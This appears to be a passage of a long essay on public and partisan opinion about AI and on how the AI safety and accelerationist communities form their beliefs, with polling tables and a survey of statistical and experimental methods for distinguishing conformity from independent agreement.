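AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran the most recent detailed poll. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

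The Pew Research Center has asked for several years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found almost no gap between the parties in June 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that, a year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds questions about regulation and data centres. The table gives the percentage of each party's supporters who chose each answer.

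| Question | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast | 76% | 54% | September 2026, Labow |
| How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | June 2025, Anderson and Bishop |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI, too much, or about the right amount? | Too little | 80% | 58% | June–July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center |
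| The same question | Too much | 8% | 9% | June–July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| What will AI's impact on the United States be over the next 10 years? | Negative | 41% | 36% | June–July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Do you oppose or support new data centres in your area? | Oppose | 69% | 54% | June–July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties differ by 22 percentage points on both the pace and the regulation of AI, but majorities of both are on the same side. Fewer than one in ten Republicans hold the accelerationist view that the government already regulates AI too much. The parties differ by only five points on whether AI will be good or bad for the country, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Republicans and Democrats therefore seem to disagree more about what the government should do than about AI itself.

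None of these questions is about catastrophe. A voter might think AI is moving too fast because of electricity bills or job losses, so the answers don't show whether Republicans have a lower p(doom) than Democrats.

Neither party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. If voters saw AI as a party issue, more of them would probably have favored their own party.

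### Bluesky and Truth Social

People who post about politics may be more divided over AI than voters. Matt Brooks, who mapped AI Twitter, and a colleague compared posts about AI on two smaller networks, using Bluesky to represent the left and Truth Social, which Trump's media company owns, to represent the right. Each had about 2 million daily users, many of whom had left Twitter for political reasons. Brooks and his colleague collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and filtered out those that weren't really about AI. They then used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each network and rate how positive or negative each claim was.

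Bluesky posts about AI were overwhelmingly negative. Even searching by hand, the colleague struggled to find posts that clearly treated AI as a force for good. Opinions on Truth Social ranged much more widely, and many were positive. Across 30 topics that users of both networks discussed, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, though some were duplicates.

The write-up said that 64% of Bluesky's claims were "very negative", compared with 15% of Truth Social's. A reader pointed out that in the accompanying graph, 64% of Bluesky's claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% were very negative, and Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. One of the authors welcomed the correction. If the graph is right, Truth Social had both more AI enthusiasts and more people who hated AI than Bluesky did, which resembles the split between Vance's two tribes.

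The researchers called the project exploratory and not rigorous enough for firm conclusions. The Truth Social data was poorer, GPT-5 sometimes took jokes literally, and heavier filtering of the Bluesky posts might have created some of the difference. They were much more confident that the lack of positive posts on Bluesky was real. But users choose which network to join and see one another's replies, so sorting or conformity could explain it.

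### How an issue acquires a party

An issue can become partisan when voters copy their leaders. In a study published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope made use of the fact that Trump had supported both sides of many issues. They told some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard he held. Few voters have firm opinions about AI policy, so Trump's influence ought to be strong.

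Some evidence suggests that it has. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, as Trump and his party embraced the technology. Trump also promoted data centres, but Annenberg found that Republican opposition to having one nearby rose from 39% to 54% in about four months of 2026. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so many must have changed their minds. Voters may need a leader's guidance on a distant question, such as whether federal law should override state law, but not on a nearby data centre that could raise their electricity bills.

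Donors can also bring an issue into a party. In 2012 Kathleen Bawn and colleagues described parties as coalitions of organised groups that help one another get the policies they care about, often while voters aren't paying attention. Their account fits the White House fairly well. Andreessen and Horowitz supported Trump, their former partner Sriram Krishnan became an adviser on AI, and the administration fought state regulation. The account fits Congress less well, because the investors couldn't keep Republican senators united once governors and populists objected. The donors also disagree with one another, and their two main networks each support candidates from both parties.

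Dislike of the other party may shape voters' views as much as loyalty to their own. Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that when a party leader endorsed a policy, the leader's own voters barely moved towards it, while the other party's voters moved away. By this account, Trump's enthusiasm for AI should have made Democrats more hostile to it.

The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025. It had already reached 46% by 2023, when Biden was president, so most of the rise can't be a reaction to Trump's policies. Tech Brew (2025) notes that concern rose in every group between 2021 and 2023, the period when ChatGPT first put AI constantly in the news.

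Dislike better explains opinions about AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll in which Republicans and Democrats had similar views of these companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the same divergence. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Technology executives had spent much of that time alongside Trump, so both loyalty and dislike could have contributed.

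Pew also found that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The change of president is a much more likely cause than a change of opinion about AI, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, Republicans will probably become the less confident party again.

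Some disagreement over regulation would probably exist without Trump, because the right has long been warier of government rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. But its model allowed politics to influence views of AI and not the reverse, so it can't show which came first.

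## How does the AI safety community reinforce its own beliefs?

The AI safety community has many more ways to influence its members than e/acc ever had, because it can offer them grants, training, jobs and sometimes a place to live. Trump's allies have attacked the community over these connections, and its own members worry about them too.

Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call the AI safety community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a reading group, follows debates on the community's forums, and takes a job at a tech company to work on the risks.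 In the evenings the student reads safety research on the same forums, and may never look elsewhere for evidence.

Most professions work a bit like this. Medical students also get their textbooks, colleagues and jobs from the profession they are joining, and that doesn't make medicine wrong. Ahmed and colleagues didn't study other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety researchers conform more than doctors or venture capitalists do. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. She said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that established institutions "so quickly fell for this hype".

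### Grants and fellowships

One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), provides most of the money for AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025, about 70% of the total from the 11 funders on the digest's list, though the figures are rough and count some money twice. A researcher whose work Coefficient dislikes has few other places to apply. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that US government agencies have little interest in funding research on alignment (making AI act according to human values).

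Coefficient's share should fall to a little over half in 2026, because other funders expect to give much more. But some of the new money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects a wave of donations once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public.

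This money could bias people in two directions. A charity that studies AI risk would lose its purpose if the risk turned out to be tiny. But if its donors own shares in Anthropic, it might hesitate to say that Anthropic should stop. Such a charity would be most comfortable believing that AI is dangerous enough to need a lot of research but not dangerous enough to shut down.

Fellowships bring new people into the field. MATS, one of the best known, pairs early-career researchers with mentors for 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows get housing, meals and $15,000, and the mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood. About 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Transformer reports that applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

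The 80% figure probably reflects sorting more than conformity, because people who compete for a place already want to work on AI safety. It may also be too high, since *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, warns that the 123 respondents were mostly the engaged and successful ones. A few alumni have gone on to make AI more capable. The earlier *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists two who joined the Anthropic team that does the main training of new models.

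Researchers could test whether the MATS fellowship changes beliefs by asking applicants for their p(doom) when they apply and again a year later, then comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. In summer 2026, MATS began reviewing applications centrally instead of leaving this to each mentor's group, which would make the comparison easier.

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum first drafted in 2022, says that many people who run outreach programmes aren't experts in AI. It warns that participants may come to believe that AI risk matters without quite knowing why, or without having met strong counterarguments.

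### Shared homes and offices

Many of these people also live near one another. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, mostly in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and some who live with, date and talk online to only one another. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, founded the organisation from which the evaluator METR grew, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet".

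The community has its own winter festival. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay, describes nearly 500 people gathering in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025 for songs and readings about humanity's past and future. At the darkest point, the organiser told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." A newcomer who attends with friends may find it harder afterwards to say that the risk from AI is about 1%.

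Some members noticed the problem years ago. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it about a year and a half later, partly because many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in that social environment. But Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a conference campus that Duncan calls the community's physical centre, so people still gather in one place.

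AI safety researchers also tend to write papers with people from their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists. The equivalent figure was 68.2% for researchers in AI ethics, a field that mostly concerns present harms such as discrimination and whose researchers often criticise AI safety. By this measure, the AI safety community is only slightly more closed than its critics. The figure would probably be high in most other specialist fields too.

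### Deferring to a few people

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people in the AI safety community who gave a date for very powerful AI had worked it out themselves. Clarke thought many were repeating a handful of forecasts, and worried that the apparent agreement would make people overconfident.

An informal survey that month asked 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum whom they deferred to on the question. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar enough assumptions to count as one group.

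The survey probably understates how much people deferred, because the respondents were volunteers and people like to say that they think for themselves. One reader admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's predicted dates had largely shaped their view even when they thought it was their own. The survey also asked only when AI would arrive, so it doesn't show whether people deferred as much about how dangerous it would be.

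Everyone has to defer to others on most questions. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends choosing one important question at a time to study properly and deferring on the rest, but warns that deference can make a question look settled when it isn't. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a LessWrong writer thinks that because so many people followed Yudkowsky, the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build superhuman AI. The writer proposes that people can keep deferring as long as they say so, for example by adding "mainly because Yudkowsky thinks so".

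People can also follow a respected thinker because the thinker's arguments are good. *What just happened?*, a history of the field, credits Christiano's public writings with moving alignment researchers towards a more practical and experimental approach. Someone who was convinced by reading them was learning rather than conforming.

### Do the community's safeguards work?

Several of the community's habits ought to limit conformity. The oldest is writing long arguments in public. An outsider can read the case for AI risk on LessWrong and look for mistakes, which is much harder to do with a meme. But long arguments only help if people who disagree read them and reply. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. According to Transformer, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already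 working with them.

Outside criticism doesn't always get a serious reply. When someone posted the opening of Ahmed and colleagues' study on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader found it hard to read and couldn't identify its main point, another suggested changing the formatting, and the third comment came from the person who posted it. This is only one thread, though, and Krueger's criticisms of the community appeared on the same site.

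Members also publish forecasts with dates and probabilities. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, for example, one writer gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. A single forecast can't be proved wrong, but readers can score a series of them. If only one in ten of someone's 50% forecasts comes true, readers should stop trusting that person's numbers. Scoring works much less well for p(doom). Nobody could check the forecasts if AI killed everyone, and if AI hasn't killed anyone by 2040, a person who put the risk at 20% can say they thought survival was more likely.

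Funders have also offered prizes for criticism of their views. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates about AI, but FTX collapsed before the contest ended. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and gave one of its two $50,000 first prizes to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its safety training. A critic could therefore win, but Open Philanthropy still chose the judges, so a change in its grants would be better evidence that the criticism had influenced it. Its spending on AI has grown since then, though AI's rapid progress could justify that regardless of the essays. Contests can also attract newcomers, and Ahmed and colleagues list them among the practices that sustain the community.

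The community's open quarrels are probably the best sign of independence. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, criticised the field's largest funder at length in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which ended with the foundation's written reply. In 2026 he announced a new grant programme whose first donors include Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main source of money. Transformer, which published the long complaint about insularity, also gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Less prominent critics might find it harder to get funding.

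Members have argued for years about whether anyone who fears AI should work at a company that builds it. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, some commenters thought Anthropic built powerful models to gain influence over its rivals, while another asked whether it simply wanted to build a "God-AI" first. These arguments haven't kept people away from the companies, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all provide mentors for MATS.

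Members seem to tolerate disagreement better than they tolerate people who act on it. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a forecasting organisation, to found a start-up that aims to automate work. On the EA Forum, *casebash's Shortform* called this "a massive burning of the commons" and suggested that such organisations be more careful about whom they hire. casebash also wanted them to employ people with varied views, to counter bias. But if employers turn away people who might one day help speed up AI, they will mostly turn away optimists.

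### Comparison with accelerationists

| | AI safety community | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A few foundations and rich donors, some of whom made their money from AI | Nobody pays most e/accs. Investors fund many of the founders. |
| What must members do? | Read a lot, and often change career | Post, or add a label to a profile |
| How do they treat dissent? | They argue with it at length, but may distrust people who go on to speed up AI. | They mock people who want to slow AI down, but let members start their own versions of e/acc. |
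| What does leaving cost? | Sometimes a job, a grant, friends or a home | Very little for most e/accs. A founder might lose an investor's goodwill. |
| Can other people check the claims? | They can check dated forecasts, but not the risk of extinction. | They can check predictions about growth and jobs, but not the "will of the universe". |

The first four rows suggest that the AI safety community can put more pressure on its members than e/acc can, whether to keep their beliefs or to keep quiet about their doubts.

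The effort of joining might also strengthen people's loyalty. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who had to pass an embarrassing test to join a discussion group liked its dull discussion more than women who had an easy test or none. Reading hundreds of pages about AI risk could have a similar effect. However, the experiment showed greater liking for the group, not greater belief in what it said, and people reading about AI risk can reject the arguments.

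The AI safety community does slightly better in the last row. Its members more often attach numbers and dates to their claims, so others have a better chance of catching their mistakes, though nobody can safely test the most important claim.

The comparison would look different if it used venture-backed founders instead of e/accs. Like members of the AI safety community, these founders depend on a small circle of people with money and strong opinions, and a founder who quits may give up years of work. Evidence against the AI safety community is also much easier to find, because its members complain about their own groupthink in public, while Andreessen's circle talks mostly in private chats.

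### Are the two camps one ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the two camps are branches of one ideology. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority). Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise the argument in *Whose Safety?*. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to early twentieth-century eugenicists and their ideas about intelligence. They also argue that the movements share a story in which a superhuman machine brings either paradise or extinction. On this view, accelerationists and pessimists disagree about how the story will end but agree that it is the one that matters. Gebru and Torres think this focus draws attention away from the people AI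 already harms, an objection Molly White has also made.

Silva and Oduro offer some evidence of that neglect. They used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But part of the gap comes from their definitions, because they told the model to count research on harms to people and groups as ethics, and research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as safety.

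The two camps share some origins. The Turing Church blogger recognised e/acc's ideas from the extropian mailing lists, where Yudkowsky also used to post. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, and only later decided that it would probably kill everyone. If Yudkowsky and an e/acc blogger both came from the same mailing lists, their shared past can't explain why Yudkowsky fears AI while the blogger wants more of it.

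Common ancestry also doesn't show that two groups form their beliefs in the same way. Astronomy and astrology grew out of the same study of the sky, but astronomers dropped the ideas that failed their tests. To show that pessimists and accelerationists are alike in how they form beliefs, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about how each group treats criticism and failed predictions. Many people in both groups also don't fit their theory. An open-source developer who dislikes restrictions on code may never have heard of the extropians, and Geoffrey Hinton spent decades in ordinary university research before he began warning about extinction.

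Gebru and Torres are right that two groups can argue fiercely without testing the assumptions they share. The quarrel between pessimists and e/accs gave outsiders no reason to believe that AI would soon become extremely powerful. AI's progress since then is much better evidence for that belief.

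## How can conformity be told apart from independent agreement?

Suppose two founders both think that releasing AI models openly is safe and that regulation does more harm than good. One worked out each view alone, and the other picked up both from friends. They would give identical answers to a survey, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence. A **conformity signature** is a measurable pattern that social influence would produce. There are five main ones:

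1. Beliefs that don't imply one another are strongly correlated.
2. Some reasonable combinations of beliefs are missing.
3. People's ties are mostly with others in their own camp.
4. People's opinions follow when a leader changes position.
5. People in different camps respond unequally to the same evidence.

All five can also appear in a group whose members think for themselves.

### Correlated beliefs

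In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people who work in technology, belief A is that open release is safe, and belief B is that regulation does more harm than good. Each belief is held by 600 people, and 500 hold both. If the beliefs were unrelated, 60% of the 600 people who hold A would also hold B, which is 360 people. The table gives the results, with the numbers expected from unrelated beliefs in brackets.

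| | Hold B | Don't hold B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold A | 500 (360) | 100 (240) |
| Don't hold A | 100 (240) | 300 (160) |

The phi coefficient measures how far the results are from the bracketed numbers. It is 0 when two beliefs are unrelated and 1 when everyone who holds either belief holds both:

phi = (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.14 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.58

Reasoning alone could produce a correlation this strong. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people distrust authority, and everyone considers the two beliefs separately, without talking to anyone. Of the people who distrust authority, 91% accept each belief, and 14% of the rest do. Then about 602 people will hold A, 602 will hold B and 505 will hold both, which matches the survey almost exactly.

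Conformity could produce the same numbers. Suppose instead that 600 people belong to an accelerationist circle, and that members have a 91% chance of picking up each belief, compared with 14% for outsiders. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask people about both distrust of authority and membership in the circle, then look at those who distrust authority but don't belong. If those people hold A and B as often as members do, the circle probably isn't responsible.

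Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, found a hidden cause of this kind. In a survey of about 1,000 American coffee drinkers, 16% of liberals preferred lattes, compared with 9% of conservatives. The gap almost disappeared when they accounted for nationalism, meaning how strongly people believed in America's superiority, and they concluded that conservatives were avoiding a drink that sounded foreign. Income, gender and the number of nearby Starbucks shops also affected who liked lattes, but none of them explained the political gap.

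This method can also hide conformity. If founders learned from one another to distrust authority, their distrust would statistically explain the correlation, but that distrust would have come from the group. Phi can miss conformity too, because if every member of a group holds both beliefs, there is no variation and phi can't be calculated. Researchers should therefore report how many people hold each belief as well as how the beliefs correlate.

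DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015), in *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, examined 22,572 correlations in an American survey that ran from 1972 to 2010. Demographic differences couldn't explain most of the links between politics and lifestyle. In their computer simulations, simulated people made friends with similar people and then copied them, which turned very small initial differences into strong ones. A slight tendency for people who like open-source software to dislike regulation could grow into a strong link in the same way.

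### Missing combinations

Six yes-or-no beliefs, such as the six claims in the optimistic package, have 64 possible combinations. The most informative are those that make sense but that hardly anyone holds, such as thinking a catastrophe unlikely but still wanting AI regulated. In a group of 500 where 80% thought a catastrophe unlikely and 20% wanted regulation, about 80 people should hold both views if the two were unrelated, so finding only five would call for an explanation.

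A rare combination of beliefs can be missing from a sample by chance. If 1% of a population holds the combination, a random sample of 500 people has a less than 1% chance of including nobody who holds it. If only 0.2% hold it, the chance is about 37%.

A survey's sample can also leave out some combinations of views. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI takeover is unlikely but favour some regulation. A survey of only self-described e/accs would miss them both, making optimists look more uniform than they are.

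### Ties within the camp

The E-I index measures how much people keep to their own group. It subtracts internal ties (I) from external ones (E) and divides by the total. If a group of accelerationists follow 170 accounts within their camp and 30 outside it, the index is:

(30 − 170) ÷ 200 = −0.70

The index runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all are external. But −0.70 means little until we know whom the group could have followed. If 85% of the available accounts belonged to accelerationists, people choosing at random would also follow 170 accelerationists out of 200. According to the documentation for egor's *EI*, a software function that calculates the index, a large group can score below zero even if its members have every possible tie to a smaller one. If ten optimists and two pessimists all know one another, the optimists have 45 ties among themselves and 20 to the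 pessimists, which gives −0.38. Everett and Borgatti describe software that corrects for group size, then checks whether the result differs from what randomly placed ties would produce.

Location can also explain part of people's apparent preference for following those who share their politics. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matched 1.1 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that location was the best predictor of who followed whom. Living in the same state made one user about four times as likely to follow another, while sharing a party made it less than twice as likely. Location accounted for 43% of Democrats' apparent preference for following other Democrats, and 30% of the equivalent preference among Republicans.

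The same thing could happen with AI, because so many people who work on it live near San Francisco. Suppose half of them live there, and optimists make up 75% of that half and 25% of the other. If everyone follows people at random within their own area, 62.5% of optimists' ties will be to other optimists, although optimists are only half of the total. Their E-I index will be −0.25 even though nobody chose whom to follow because of their beliefs. Comparing people who live in the same city would remove most of this effect.

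A strong preference for one's own camp doesn't show that its members hold unusual views. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, therefore identify an echo chamber only where opinion is split and people mostly interact with those who agree with them. They measure these two conditions separately. They found echo chambers on Facebook and Twitter but not on Reddit or Gab, where users formed a single community that leaned one way. By this definition, a forum where everyone agrees isn't an echo chamber unless the study also includes people who disagree.

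Conformity can also occur without separate circles of friends. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model in which people belong to one of two groups but meet at random. They learn what others like and adjust their own opinions to fit their loyalties. One group came to like lattes and the other to dislike them, though nobody had started with a real preference. An E-I index near zero therefore wouldn't prove that accelerationists think independently, since they could learn what their side believes from arguments with pessimists.

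### Why sorting looks like influence

Even with a perfect map of who knows whom, researchers would face a harder problem, which the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem. He compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell which one causes the other to move, however long they watch.

Suppose researchers score optimism about AI from 0 to 100, and the members of a founders' club average 80. Each founder's own experience might account for all 80 points, with no influence from the club. Or experience might account for only 40 points, with each founder adding half of the club's average, which is another 40. If the founders have similar experience, researchers can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

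More varied data can help, but only if researchers already know whose opinions matter to each person. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) shows that they can't identify those people from behaviour alone. An engineer might look to colleagues, investors or strangers on Twitter, and researchers who guess wrong could find influence where there is none.

Friends may also act alike without influencing each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump, they may have met because they both like thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Stopping Joey would help save Ian only in the first case.

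Surveying the same people repeatedly isn't enough to tell conformity from independent agreement. Suppose an unmeasured taste for risk makes people both join founders' circles and dismiss the dangers of AI. Joey's opinion last year is a clue to his own taste for risk and, because friends tend to be alike, to that of his friend Ian. Ian's taste for risk affects what he thinks now, so Joey's old opinion will help predict Ian's new one even if they have never discussed AI.

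Some researchers have looked for influence in one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, then Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas tested this idea by simulating a network of 400 people who never influenced one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friends still appeared to have more influence than the people who named them. A study could therefore find that Verdon's followers grew more like him than he grew like them, even if he persuaded no one.

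Influence can also look like independent reasoning. In another of their simulations, people of two types mostly knew others of their own type. Everyone chose between two options at random, then repeatedly copied their friends. One option soon became more common among one type, although type had no effect on anyone's choice, and later the pattern reversed. If founders are more optimistic than academics, for example, founders might have learned something from their work, or people in each profession might have copied whichever view happened to catch on first.

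Shalizi and Thomas suggest some ways to tell conformity apart from independent agreement. One is to measure everything that leads people both to form ties and to hold their beliefs, but that is rarely possible. Experiments are usually more practical.

### Responses to the same evidence

If conformity affects how people judge evidence, optimists and pessimists should respond differently to the same study. But they may appear to do so just because they start from different estimates. Suppose a study leads a pessimist and an optimist to each double their odds of catastrophe. The pessimist's p(doom) rises from 50% to 67%, and the optimist's from 1% to about 2%. The pessimist has moved 17 percentage points and the optimist only one, though both gave the study the same weight. Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds rather than in percentage points.

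People might still weigh the study differently. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. This can be rational, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake. If a study found that seat belts caused deaths, most people would sensibly check its methods before believing it.

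A better test would ask people to judge the methods both before and after they learn the result. Researchers could describe an experiment testing whether AI agents disobey instructions, ask how reliable it sounds, then tell half of the participants that the agents disobeyed and half that they didn't. If optimists lowered their opinion of the methods only after hearing that the agents had disobeyed, and pessimists only after hearing the opposite, both would be judging the experiment partly by its result. That would be evidence of motivated reasoning, but the motive could be money or pride rather than loyalty to a group.

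### Following people before and after they join

Panel surveys, which follow the same people over time, can at least show whether people held a belief before they joined a community. Suppose 60% of engineers who later join an accelerationist group already think a catastrophe unlikely, compared with 40% of similar engineers who never join. A year after the first group joins, the shares are 80% and 50%. Membership can't have caused the initial gap of 20 percentage points, so that gap is evidence that people who already held this view were more likely to join. The share then rose in both groups, perhaps because of the news, but it rose by 10 points more among those who joined. If the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, joining could explain at most those 10 points.

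That is a big assumption, because people may join a group when their views are already changing. Surveying people several times before any of them join would show whether future members were already becoming more optimistic. An unmeasured taste for risk could still affect both who joins and how their opinions later change.

Panels should also ask about subjects other than AI. *Are we always in strife?* (Nasim, Weber and colleagues, 2022) followed Australian Twitter accounts that had taken sides over same-sex marriage in 2017. Opponents of same-sex marriage were more likely to blame arsonists for the bushfires of 2019–20, but an account's stance on marriage didn't predict its stance in discussions of the 2019 election. If newcomers to e/acc changed their minds about nuclear power and birth rates as well as AI, something they had learned about AI would be a weaker explanation for the change.

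### Assigning people to groups at random

Random assignment solves the problem of sorting because people don't choose their company. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and divided them at random into ten "worlds". Everyone gave opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues. Participants in eight worlds could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two couldn't.

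In the two worlds without this information, the parties didn't differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight, they split on many. On 13 issues, Democrats agreed more often than Republicans in at least one world and less often in at least one other. The answers of the first ten people predicted the eventual split much better than the answers people gave independently.

For example, people in one world who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), while those in another world tended to expect that it would be (+0.20). Anyone who saw only one of these worlds could have invented a good explanation for why the two opinions go together.

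The experiment suggests a test for real-world belief packages. Optimists in countries with little contact with American Twitter should hold a similar package if shared reasons connect the beliefs, but the package should vary from place to place if it is an accident of who posted first. Local laws and industries would complicate the comparison. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and influence was weaker in a second version of the experiment that asked participants to think about why a party might agree.

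Neither version let people talk, so neither shows what happens when group members argue. A start-up incubator could randomly assign new founders to discussion groups with an optimistic or a pessimistic majority. Some groups would see only the majority's arguments, and others only the vote count. Founders who changed their minds after reading the arguments might have been persuaded. If the vote count alone changed their minds, conformity would be more likely, though some might reasonably treat other founders' opinions as evidence. The researchers should ask for each founder's p(doom) in private, and again some months later, to check that the founders weren't just being polite. They would also need many groups, because if 200 founders met in only ten, one persuasive speaker could change the opinions of a tenth of the sample.

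### When a leader changes position

A leader's sudden reversal can work like an experiment, because followers already belong to the group and didn't choose the new position. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) happened to be surveying the same Danish voters five times around two such reversals. The Danish Liberal Party changed its position on unemployment benefits and early retirement, which directly affect people's income. The party's supporters moved with it, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. They had supported the party before it changed position, so sorting is a poor explanation.

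However, an earlier study by Slothuus, *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, found that even strong supporters didn't follow uncritically when their party suddenly changed how it presented an issue. Some people may also have changed their minds because the party gave them good reasons.

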